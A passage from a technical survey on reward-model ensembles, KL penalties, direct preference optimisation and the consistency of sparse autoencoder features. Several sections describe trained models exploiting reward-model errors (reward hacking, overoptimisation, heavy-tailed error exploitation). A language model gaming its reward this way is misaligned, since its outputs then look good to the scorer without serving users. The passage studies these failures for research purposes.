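Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that an ensemble is good at showing uncertainty about close decisions on familiar responses, but far from the training data its members may all extrapolate in the same direction. For example, people slightly preferred longer summaries, so every member can learn that longer is better, and none was trained on examples of people rejecting a summary for being twice the usual length. The preference for lists is harder to explain, because lists were equally common among preferred and rejected replies. It may come from another property that tends to go with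 lists, or from pretraining, since all five pretraining runs drew on the same collection of web text.

### Two earlier verdicts

Two earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about ensembles whose members shared a single pretrained model. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tried to reduce human labour by asking people to compare only the pairs of summaries on which the ensemble's members disagreed most. After 4,096 comparisons, the resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen pairs.

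To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human judges with a model whose preferences they knew exactly. The members' disagreement about a pair only weakly predicted the ensemble's error on it. The correlation was 0.25 with three members and highest, at 0.36, with 42. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they were all fine-tuned from one pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment with pretraining seeds supports this. The negative result was about choosing which comparisons to collect. Gleave and Irving did not test whether a language model trained on the combined score would do better.

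Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested that in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* and were much more optimistic. Instead of human judges, they used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters to label the comparisons for much smaller reward models and to score the final results. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, ensembles of five improved the final gold score by up to about 30%, and by up to about 75% when they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate human disagreement.

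With those noisy labels, optimising the mean eventually lowered the gold score, but optimising the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance, did not. These cautious rules also helped in reinforcement learning, though they needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. A penalty strength of 0.01 was enough for them, whereas a single reward model needed 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

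Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ensembles practically eliminate the problem in best-of-n sampling. Their set-up made that conclusion easier to reach because the true reward was also a neural network. If it scored long lists too highly, as the small models did, lists would have counted as a real improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons, so they could recognise errors that the reward models shared. In their experiments, cautious rules also had little advantage over the mean, so that advantage may be specific to small reward models with very noisy labels.

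### What reward models keep from pretraining

The pretraining runs in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment differed only in their seeds. Developers usually start from different companies' models, and that choice has more systematic effects. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, each built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every entry in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

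In earlier work, members of the same team studied two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same comparisons. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom". Across 54 versions of the question, the new study found that Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher, while Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, as it should if the difference is in values and not just in how familiar the words are.

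The difference was already present in the language models before reward training. In every pairing of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models tested, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, Llama favoured "Freedom" over "Love" relative to Gemma, and the gap generally grew with size. Making reward models larger is therefore unlikely to solve the problem on its own.

To test whether training on comparisons could remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from small Llama and Gemma models with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the difference shrank during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Largely removing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma ones after 100,000.

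Two reward models from another team still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. The team used a regularizer to preserve each model's ability to write text. This may also have preserved the inherited values, but nobody has tested that directly.

These results resemble the two-weight example, in which gradient descent from different starting points ended at different solutions. Comparisons of chat replies rarely bear on whether love matters more than freedom, so a reward model's answer depends largely on the model it started from. More comparisons narrow the gap, so data can break at least part of this tie. The evidence comes mainly from one-word answers, and only preliminary results extend it to longer ones.

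Five Llama-based reward models in an ensemble can therefore agree about freedom even if the people who made the comparisons expressed no view on it. Mixing Llama-based and Gemma-based models would reveal the difference, and averaging their scores would give a compromise, but there is no reason to expect the compromise to match what those people want.

### When averaging works

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that averaging reward models helps when each model's score is the true reward plus an error that averages out to zero over many training runs. A language model optimised for the mean of n such reward models approaches the one we would get from the true reward as n grows. The upper bound on the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so using four times as many reward models halves the bound.

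They leave systematic errors to future work, but those errors caused the trouble in the experiments. If every Llama-based reward model overrates "Freedom", the average of a thousand of them will overrate it too, rather than approach the true reward.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging helps when errors are partly shared. If J models each have errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between the errors of two models is ρ, then the error of the mean has variance

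σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

As J grows, this approaches σ²ρ, not zero. In one of their tests, four reward models reduced error only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would have. If the models' errors are equally large, this implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would reduce error only as much as 1.8 independent ones.

The figure of 1.5 is uncertain because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned model. Random mistakes by that model look like errors that all four reward models share, which makes the ensemble seem less useful than it is. Any mistakes that it does share with the four would make the ensemble seem more useful than it is.

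The error that remains after averaging matters more when we choose from more responses. If we pick the highest-scoring of K responses, and large errors are no more common than under a bell curve, the ensemble's score for that response is too high by at most √(2v ln K) on average, where v is the variance of the mean's error. With K = 16 and σ = 1, this limit is 2.4 for a single model, 1.9 for the four correlated models and 1.2 for four independent ones. The limit grows slowly but indefinitely as K increases.

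Afrin and Shihab also tested five reward models on 120 school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and about 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer. Picking the answer with the highest mean score across the five models gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, and picking the one with the highest minimum score did so for 10.8%. None of the more elaborate rules did reliably better than the mean. Using all five models instead of one raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Combining the models reduced overrating more clearly than it improved the picks.

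Drawing an ensemble's members from different model families does not guarantee independent errors either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families judged solutions to mathematics problems, and the reward was the average log-probability they gave to the answer "Yes". The Qwen judge was also the model being trained. Its accuracy improved at first, then fell with longer training while the ensemble's reward kept rising. These judges had not been trained on comparisons, so the result applies more to ensembles in general than to reward models.

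### What an ensemble's spread measures

Each model's error consists of a part that all the ensemble's members share and a part of its own. Afrin and Shihab show that the spread of the ensemble's scores, which developers often treat as a measure of its uncertainty, reflects only the members' own parts. Averaging the scores reduces those parts but keeps the shared one. For centred models with equally large errors, the average spread, measured as a variance, is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. The table applies this formula to four models with σ² = 1.

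| Correlation between errors | Variance of the mean's error | Average spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.08 |

The last two columns always add up to 1. So if the members of two ensembles have equally large individual errors, the ensemble whose members nearly always agree may be much less reliable than the one whose members often disagree. A low spread is reassuring only if we have another reason to think the members don't share the same errors.

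Without centring, the spread also includes the arbitrary constants described at the start of this section. In the example, centring reduced the gap between the two models' scores for response 1 from 8 points to 1.5, although it didn't change either model's prediction for any comparison.

No analysis of the scores alone can reveal the shared error. Suppose three models score a response 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1. Its true quality may be 5, with tiny errors, or 2, with every model overrating it by about 3. Both cases give the same scores and the same spread. Afrin and Shihab prove in general that true quality is not identifiable from the ensemble, because adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves the scores unchanged.

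The spread in members' scores can still reveal a response that only one member overrates, which is the kind of error an ensemble can correct. Gleave and Irving's correlation of 0.36 suggests that the spread gives some indication of where errors lie, but not enough to rely on.

Measuring the shared error requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as answers that a program can check. Afrin and Shihab tried to put a guaranteed limit on this error using 80 pairs of answers to mathematics problems, but the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a precise one would require about 100,000 pairs. For open-ended prompts, which a program can't check, they compared two outside reward models from different families as possible standards. The two models' rankings of the responses were weakly negatively correlated (−0.21).

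## What does the penalty for leaving the starting model decide?

When developers train a language model to maximise a reward model's score, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, normally the model that training started from. The penalty keeps responses similar to those that people compared to train the reward model, where its scores are most reliable. It also helps preserve earlier skills and breaks ties between models that earn the same reward.

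### The reference model, reweighted by reward

The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the trained model gives response y to a prompt with probability π(y), and the reference model gives it with probability π_ref(y), the divergence is the sum over all responses of

π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

The divergence between the trained model and the reference model is zero if the two are identical, and large if the trained model often gives responses that the reference model almost never gives. Training maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence.

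To find the best probabilities, we set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows in a few lines, log π(y) must then equal log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant, so

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes Z but not the probabilities, so the free constants that cause problems in some ensembles cause none here.

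Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and the reference model gives them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The table compares the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for varying its responses and doesn't use a reference model.

| Extra reward for the rarer response | Strength (β) | Its probability with the KL penalty | Its probability with an entropy bonus of the same strength |
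|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

When two responses have equal rewards, a KL penalty of any strength preserves the reference model's split of 0.9 and 0.1 between them. The rarer response becomes the more likely one only if its reward exceeds the other's by more than about 2.2β. Tikhonov's method has the same property, with his reference point z₀ playing the role of the reference model.

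The penalty preserves the starting model's habits wherever different responses earn the same reward. A language model can inherit a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" from both its own pretraining and its reward model's pretraining.

The formula describes the optimum, which real training may not reach. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest possible reward for each amount of divergence on a safety task and a summarisation task. Best-of-n sampling came close to this limit, but two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short. When people disagree, the penalty also interacts with a hidden voting rule. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), in the ideal case training increases a response's probability by a larger factor the higher its Borda count.

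### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) turned the formula round to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is one of the free constants for each prompt that comparisons can't determine, so it drops out. The remaining terms involve only the two language models, so developers can adjust the trained model directly until its log-ratios predict people's choices.

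Direct preference optimisation treats two reward functions as the same if, for each prompt, they differ only by a constant. For a given reference model and β, all reward functions in the same equivalence class have the same optimal language model. From each class, the method selects the reward function for which log Z(x) is zero, so the reward is exactly β times the log-ratio of the optimal model's probability to the reference model's.

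*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) analyses a version of the method without a reference model, which selects the reward β log π(y | x) from the same class. Suppose β is 1 and people prefer the rarer response 73% of the time, which implies a reward gap of 1.

| Reference probabilities | Reward of the common response | Reward of the rarer response | Trained model's probability of the rarer response |
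|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | −0.16 | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.62 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| None | −1.31 | −0.31 | 0.73 |

The choice of reference model makes a difference, but which member of the class the method selects does not, because the gap is 1 in every row. Although people prefer the second response in all three cases, the first trained model gives it less than a quarter of the time.

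The class of equivalent rewards is larger if we treat each token (a word or part of a word) as a separate action. *From r to Q* (2024) shows that two rewards then differ by potential shaping if direct preference optimisation cannot distinguish them, the same ambiguity as in inverse reinforcement learning. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies a variant in which any function of the text so far can be added to the reward for the next token, and again finds one representative per class.

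We can also apply the formula to a model that someone else trained. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares a model's probabilities before and after reinforcement learning, treats the log-ratio as an implicit reward, and uses it to train another model. The log-ratio determines the reward only up to a positive scale factor and a constant for each prompt. The method also assumes that the first model reached the optimum, which the results for PPO and GRPO make doubtful.

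Direct preference optimisation has a further tie that is not obvious from the formula, because its loss depends only on responses that appear in the comparisons. Suppose a prompt has two compared responses and a third that nobody compared. The loss is the same whether the model gives the third response 1% or 90% of the time, as long as the ratio between the other two stays the same. The trained model may keep the third response about as likely as it was under the reference model, but the loss doesn't ensure this.

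### Why tiny changes in reward can cause large changes in behaviour

Without a penalty for leaving the starting model, the objective does not depend on that model, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Every way of splitting probability between two equally rewarded responses is then equally good. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, argues that such ties make trained behaviour fragile.

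Suppose two responses each earn a reward of 1 and the model gives each half the time. If we add 0.001 to the second reward, the only policy that maximizes expected reward gives the second response every time. If we add it to the first reward instead, that policy always gives the first response. With ten tied responses, each equally likely, raising one reward by any amount moves 90% of the probability to that response.

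Xu proves that this can happen at any tie in a task with many steps. The proof slightly raises the long-run value of one tied action, then works backwards to find rewards that would produce that value. These rewards are always close to the original ones. A tiny change in the rewards changes the best achievable return only slightly and can't make a clearly inferior action optimal, but it can remove actions from the tied set.

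Ties are common in practice because a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one gives all correct answers the same score, whether they are short, rambling or badly formatted. Small extra rewards can break these ties. Xu's example is a 2025 method by Aggarwal and Welleck that subtracts 0.0003 for each token an answer is over or under the requested length. Models trained this way kept to the requested lengths and solved more problems than a baseline with a hard limit. But this penalty does more than break ties, since an answer that is 1,000 tokens too long loses 0.3, almost a third of the reward for being correct.

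Xu also uses incomplete rewards to explain why training for reasoning can make models worse at following instructions. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, such training raised one 7-billion-parameter model's share of mathematics problems solved from 13.6% to 28.4%, but lowered the share of its answers that met all the user's constraints from 16.0% to 10.5%. Breaking the constraints probably went with something that helped earn reward, such as longer reasoning. A tie in reward between meeting and breaking them wouldn't explain the fall by itself, because it wouldn't favor breaking them.

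An entropy bonus of strength α removes the jumps. Xu proves that if no reward changes by more than d, the share of probability that moves in any state is at most

d / (2α(1 − γ)),

where γ is the discount. For a single choice, γ is 0, so with α = 0.1 a change of 0.001 moves at most half a percentage point. The cost is that the model sometimes chooses worse responses. With two responses whose rewards differ by 0.1, it gives the worse one 27% of the time. Reducing α to 0.01 almost eliminates these mistakes but makes the guarantee ten times weaker. The guarantee is also weak for long tasks. At a discount of 0.99 and α = 0.1, the same change of 0.001 could move up to 50 percentage points.

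Xu describes the KL penalty only as a tie-breaker, but the closed-form solution shows that it also makes behaviour change more gradually as reward changes. At β = 0.1, an extra reward of 0.001 raises the rarer response's probability only from 10% to 10.1%. At β = 0.001, the same extra reward raises the probability to 23%, and an extra reward of 0.01 raises it to more than 99.9%, so behaviour can still change almost abruptly when the penalty is very weak.

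Xu used this value of 0.001 in experiments with a 72-billion-parameter model that handles text and images. Three reward models scored its responses to prompts about safety, human values and general topics. A second training run slightly modified the safety reward model and kept everything else the same. A third used the original reward models but left out about 200 prompts that annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Both changes led to large differences on safety and human-values benchmarks unlike the training data.

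These results fit the theory but support it only weakly. Xu doesn't say how large the modification to the reward model was, and reports no repeated runs with different seeds, though D'Amour and colleagues found that a new seed alone can change a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The experiments also don't show that the original rewards were tied, or that a similar change would have had less effect without ties. Xu acknowledges that the theory still lacks systematic empirical tests.

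### Staying close without a penalty

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the starting model even without a penalty for leaving it, although ties could allow it to end far away.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task, they compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy given answers, with reinforcement learning that rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. They tried dozens of settings and tested the models on unrelated skills. With reinforcement learning, the old skills remained almost unchanged as the new one improved. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning did about as well on the new task but lost much more of their old skills, especially when the new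 task was mathematics.

To study what causes forgetting, researchers built a small task that deliberately allowed several equally correct answers. A network had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing that the network had previously learned to classify. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%. For the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71%.

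Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that might explain this. It trains on responses the model has just written (*on-policy* data), and it pushes the model away from wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the science questions to test these differences separately. The two methods that used the model's own responses kept it close to the starting model, even though one of them ignored wrong answers, while the two that used outside responses moved it further away.

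Suppose the starting model gives one correct answer 45% of the time, another correct answer 5% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. If we discard the wrong answers, the two correct ones are split 90% to 10%, which is also the split a vanishingly small KL penalty would select. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that discarding wrong answers always gives the perfect solution closest to the starting model in KL divergence, and that policy-gradient training converges to this solution under certain conditions.

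The proof relies on an idealised procedure that alternates between reweighting the model's outputs and refitting the model to them. By contrast, in the earlier example, the basic policy-gradient method turned two equally successful strategies with starting probabilities of 20% and 10% into a split of about 14 to 1. That split has a divergence of about 1.41 from the starting model. The closest solution would keep the ratio at 2 to 1, with a divergence of 1.20, and copying a teacher who always uses the second strategy would give 2.30. Reinforcement learning therefore tends towards solutions close to the starting model, but it does not always find the closest one.

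The small task supports this reading. When Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the perfect set of labels closest to the starting model and fine-tuned the network on it, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depends on the solution that training reaches, and reinforcement learning is only one way to reach a solution close to the starting model. They do not know why distance on a new task predicts forgetting of old ones, or whether it still does for the largest models.

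### When the reward is wrong

Staying close to the starting model is also supposed to limit the damage from errors in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely to do this if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not exponentially rare.

Suppose the reward model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ on the starting model's responses. A trained model could copy the starting model almost all the time but raise the share of responses with errors above t to 10/t. This adds at least 10 to the average score. The table shows the resulting KL divergence for this error and for a light-tailed error that exceeds t with probability e^(−t).

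| Threshold t | New share of responses above t | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the model can get the same gain with almost no penalty by exploiting ever rarer and larger errors. True quality stays about the same because the model's other responses hardly change. In the closed-form solution, Z becomes infinite, so no optimum exists. With the light tail, any strategy that adds 10 to the average score has a divergence of at least 7.6.

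Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the larger one's scores looked roughly bell-shaped. They also searched for text that would get an extreme score. Using the best text they found in 1% of responses would add about 0.02 to the average reward, at a divergence of 13.35. The search found no sign of heavy tails, but it covered only a tiny part of all possible text.

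The assumption of independence is less plausible. Suppose a reward model makes errors only on mediocre responses. If the errors are large enough, the highest scores go to overrated mediocre responses, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero. Gao and colleagues had earlier found that training too hard against small reward models lowers true quality, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence is the reason. The shared bias toward lists and long summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles could be another case.

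The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad solutions with high scores exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both grow during training, in which case true quality might still improve. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

Some alternatives to the standard penalty have the same weakness. Kwa and colleagues expect a fixed limit on the divergence to fail too, and they prove that selecting only responses above a high score threshold fails when errors have a sufficiently heavy tail. Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising changes in how often an agent visits each state, because small changes in its actions can lead to very different outcomes. Their penalty addresses this problem, but if it is a KL divergence, it can still fail when errors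 are heavy-tailed.

Limiting the size of the reward rules out this failure. Researchers who train agents on Atari games often clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. But choosing a limit also means deciding which differences in reward matter. A stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

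## Do sparse autoencoders find a model's features or choose them?

Ties also affect the tools researchers use to look inside a trained model. As a language model reads text, each layer produces a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers for every token, called an *activation*. Interpretability researchers want to know what these numbers represent. Studying them one at a time rarely works, because a single number often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more *features* (properties of the text, such as being in Hebrew or mentioning a disease) than its activations have numbers, so the features have to overlap.

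A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network meant to separate a model's features by rewriting each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Developers have trained SAEs on models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and individual entries often respond to something recognisable, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Many researchers hoped that SAEs would eventually list every feature in a model, which might make it possible to check that the model never lies. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out that this hope seems to assume there is one correct list.

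### From activation to code and back

An SAE's encoder multiplies an activation x by a matrix, adds an offset to each result and sets most of the results to zero. This produces a *code* f, with one number for each dictionary entry. Each entry is a direction, written as a list of numbers as long as the activation. The decoder multiplies each entry by its number in the code, then adds up the results and a fixed offset to give a reconstruction x̂. In one typical SAE for GPT-2, an activation has 768 numbers, the dictionary has 16,384 entries, and each code has 64 nonzero numbers.

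Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and S(f) is a penalty on codes that use many entries. Nobody labels the features in advance. The dictionary has far more entries than an activation has numbers, so many codes could reproduce the same activation exactly, and the sparsity penalty narrows them down.

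With an *L1 penalty*, S(f) is the sum of the absolute values in the code. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, note that training could reduce this penalty by lengthening every entry and shrinking the numbers in the code, without making the code sparser. Developers therefore fix the length of each entry at 1. The main alternative, *TopK*, needs no penalty because it keeps the k largest numbers in the code and sets the rest to zero. A variant, BatchTopK, applies the limit to a whole batch of activations, so some activations can use more entries than others. JumpReLU learns a separate cut-off for each entry.

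### Two codes for one activation

Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers and the dictionary has three entries: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, or about (0.71, 0.71). We can call them "blue", "square" and "blue square", after an example from Leask and colleagues. Most SAEs don't allow negative numbers in the code, which leaves exactly two codes that reproduce the activation (2, 1) using two entries.

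| "Blue" | "Square" | "Blue square" | Active entries | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 2 | 2.41 |

Both codes have two active entries, so a TopK rule with k = 2 allows either. Which one we get depends on the encoder's weights, which depend on where training started and how it proceeded. The L1 penalty favours the code that uses "blue square". It also reduces accuracy slightly, as Tikhonov's penalty did with the two weights. At λ = 1, the code with the lowest total loss reconstructs the activation as (1.5, 0.79).

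The choice of code matters if someone uses it to change the model's behavior. Suppose a researcher tries to remove "square" by setting its number to zero. With the code in the top row, the activation becomes (2, 0). With the other code, the number is already zero, so the activation doesn't change.

### The same data with different seeds

The dictionary in this example was fixed, but a real SAE also has to learn its dictionary, which allows more ties. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Each SAE's dictionary had about 32,000 entries, and only the random starting weights differed.

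The order of entries in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they first had to pair the entries up. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once for the encoders' directions and once for the decoders'. An entry counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so matches this close are very unlikely to be chance, although matched directions can still be up to about 45 degrees apart.

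By this test, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their entries. SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 entries, shared 30%. Even when Paulo and Belrose compared an SAE for Pythia with eight others, about 35% of its entries had no match in any of them.

Many of the unmatched entries had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The entry paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short runs of characters inside longer words. So a single training run seems to miss features that another run would have found, though entries that appeared in more runs tended to be easier to explain.

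The overlap also depended on the SAE's settings. It fell as the dictionary grew and as more entries could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more entries between seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. Earlier studies reported that over 90% of entries were shared between seeds on GPT-2, but they used smaller dictionaries and a different activation function.

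Training every SAE from the same seed can hide the problem. Google DeepMind did this for its public Gemma Scope collection, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that this is why other researchers could match its entries across layers.

### Why another team found more agreement

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that consistent dictionaries are achievable. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M with three different seeds and got a consistency score of about 0.80. This score is the average absolute cosine similarity between paired decoder directions, not the percentage of shared entries. It uses no threshold and does not include the encoder.

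Suppose seven of ten pairs have a cosine of 0.95 and the other three have 0.45. The average is 0.80, and 70% of the pairs pass a threshold of 0.7. If all ten have a cosine of 0.69, the average drops only to 0.69, but none pass. Including the encoder in the comparison can also make a large difference. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits. In one set-up, 48% of entries had a close match in another run's decoder, but only 1.7% passed Paulo and Belrose's full test.

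Song and colleagues also used dictionaries with half as many entries as Paulo and Belrose's, studied a different part of the model and, for each type of SAE, reported the settings that gave the most consistent dictionaries. Their result shows how consistent SAEs can be after careful tuning, while Paulo and Belrose's is closer to what a researcher might get without aiming for consistency.

Similarity also varied widely around the 0.80 average, depending on how often an entry was active. Entries active fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens averaged 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most active group. Someone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour would therefore rely on the least consistent part of the dictionary.

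Song and colleagues also explain when a dictionary should be unique. The main requirement is that two different codes with at most k active entries never give the same reconstruction, which the three-entry example violates. If an SAE meets this requirement and perfectly reconstructs a sufficiently varied set of activations, its dictionary is fixed except for the order and scale of the entries. In one test, TopK recovered 16 artificial features with an average similarity of 0.97, but the SAE had the right number of entries and the right k, which nobody knows for a real model. When an SAE had 160 entries for 80 true features, the entries still matched the features well (0.95), but separate runs matched each other less well (0.77) because several entries could stand for the same feature.

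Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than L1, partly because their L1 dictionaries contained many rarely active entries, while Paulo and Belrose found L1 more consistent. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) supports Paulo and Belrose. On GPT-2, with about the same number of active entries, 81% of the entries in an L1 dictionary reappeared in at least 95% of other runs, compared with 52% for TopK. As in the two-code example, the reason may be that an L1 penalty breaks ties that a limit on the number of active entries leaves open. However, the L1 dictionary was less accurate, explaining 83% of the variance in activations, compared with 89% for TopK.

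### What more data can settle

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. SAEs trained on far less data than the reference often reconstructed activations nearly as well, but their dictionaries needed much more data to converge. For BatchTopK SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 2B, the share of entries that passed the strict test rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million.

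Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens. As they added data, the share of entries that almost never reappeared in other runs fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. So with this kind of training, more data breaks some of these ties but not all.

### How dictionary size changes the features

Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs for GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 entries. They inserted entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, one at a time. An entry had added information the smaller dictionary lacked if the reconstruction improved, and had duplicated something already there if it got worse. Entries without a close match in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction. For example, the SAE with 1,536 entries had one for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 had nothing like it.

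A larger dictionary can add features that a smaller one lacks, but it may also split a feature into narrower ones or combine several into one. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries can describe a blue square using two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine entries can have one for each combination and describe the same object using only "blue square". The sparsity rule favours the nine combinations because each object then needs one active entry instead of two, even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

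Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the dictionary of an SAE with 49,152 entries, treating each entry as if it were an activation. An entry for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for science, famous people, Germany and astronomy, and less obvious ones for electricity and words beginning with E. A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right original entry from five options 73% of the time.

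The breakdown accounted for only 55% of the variation in the original dictionary, and the researchers also had to choose a dictionary size for the second SAE. The result therefore shows that many entries can be divided further, but not that the parts are the model's basic units. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and recommend trying several sizes for each task.

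### What each type of encoder assumes

The type of encoder also limits what an SAE can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out the region of activations in which an entry can be active. In a standard L1 or JumpReLU SAE, that region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so an entry can pick out a concept cleanly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. In a TopK SAE, an entry is active only if it is among the k largest, so the regions can have more complicated shapes. But TopK works well only if concepts lie in different directions and all need about the same number of entries.

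They tested this on artificial clusters of points, each representing a concept. In two dimensions, some clusters were far from the origin, while others were so close to it that no straight line could separate them from the rest. They scored each SAE's best entries from 0 to 1 by how accurately those entries picked out a cluster. The L1 and JumpReLU SAEs scored 1 on a cluster that a line could separate, but never above 0.5 on one that a line could not.

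Another test used five clusters that varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions, respectively. TopK explained at least 80% of the variation in a cluster only when k was larger than that cluster's number of directions. So any k that kept the code sparse for the simplest cluster was too small for the most complex one.

Hindupur and colleagues then designed an encoder called SpaDE, which measures an activation's distance from learned reference points. It scored 1 on both kinds of two-dimensional cluster. SpaDE also relies on the assumption that concepts are separated by distance, and it can split one concept into several special cases. Hindupur and colleagues present it as an example of matching an encoder to the data, not as the best encoder for every purpose.

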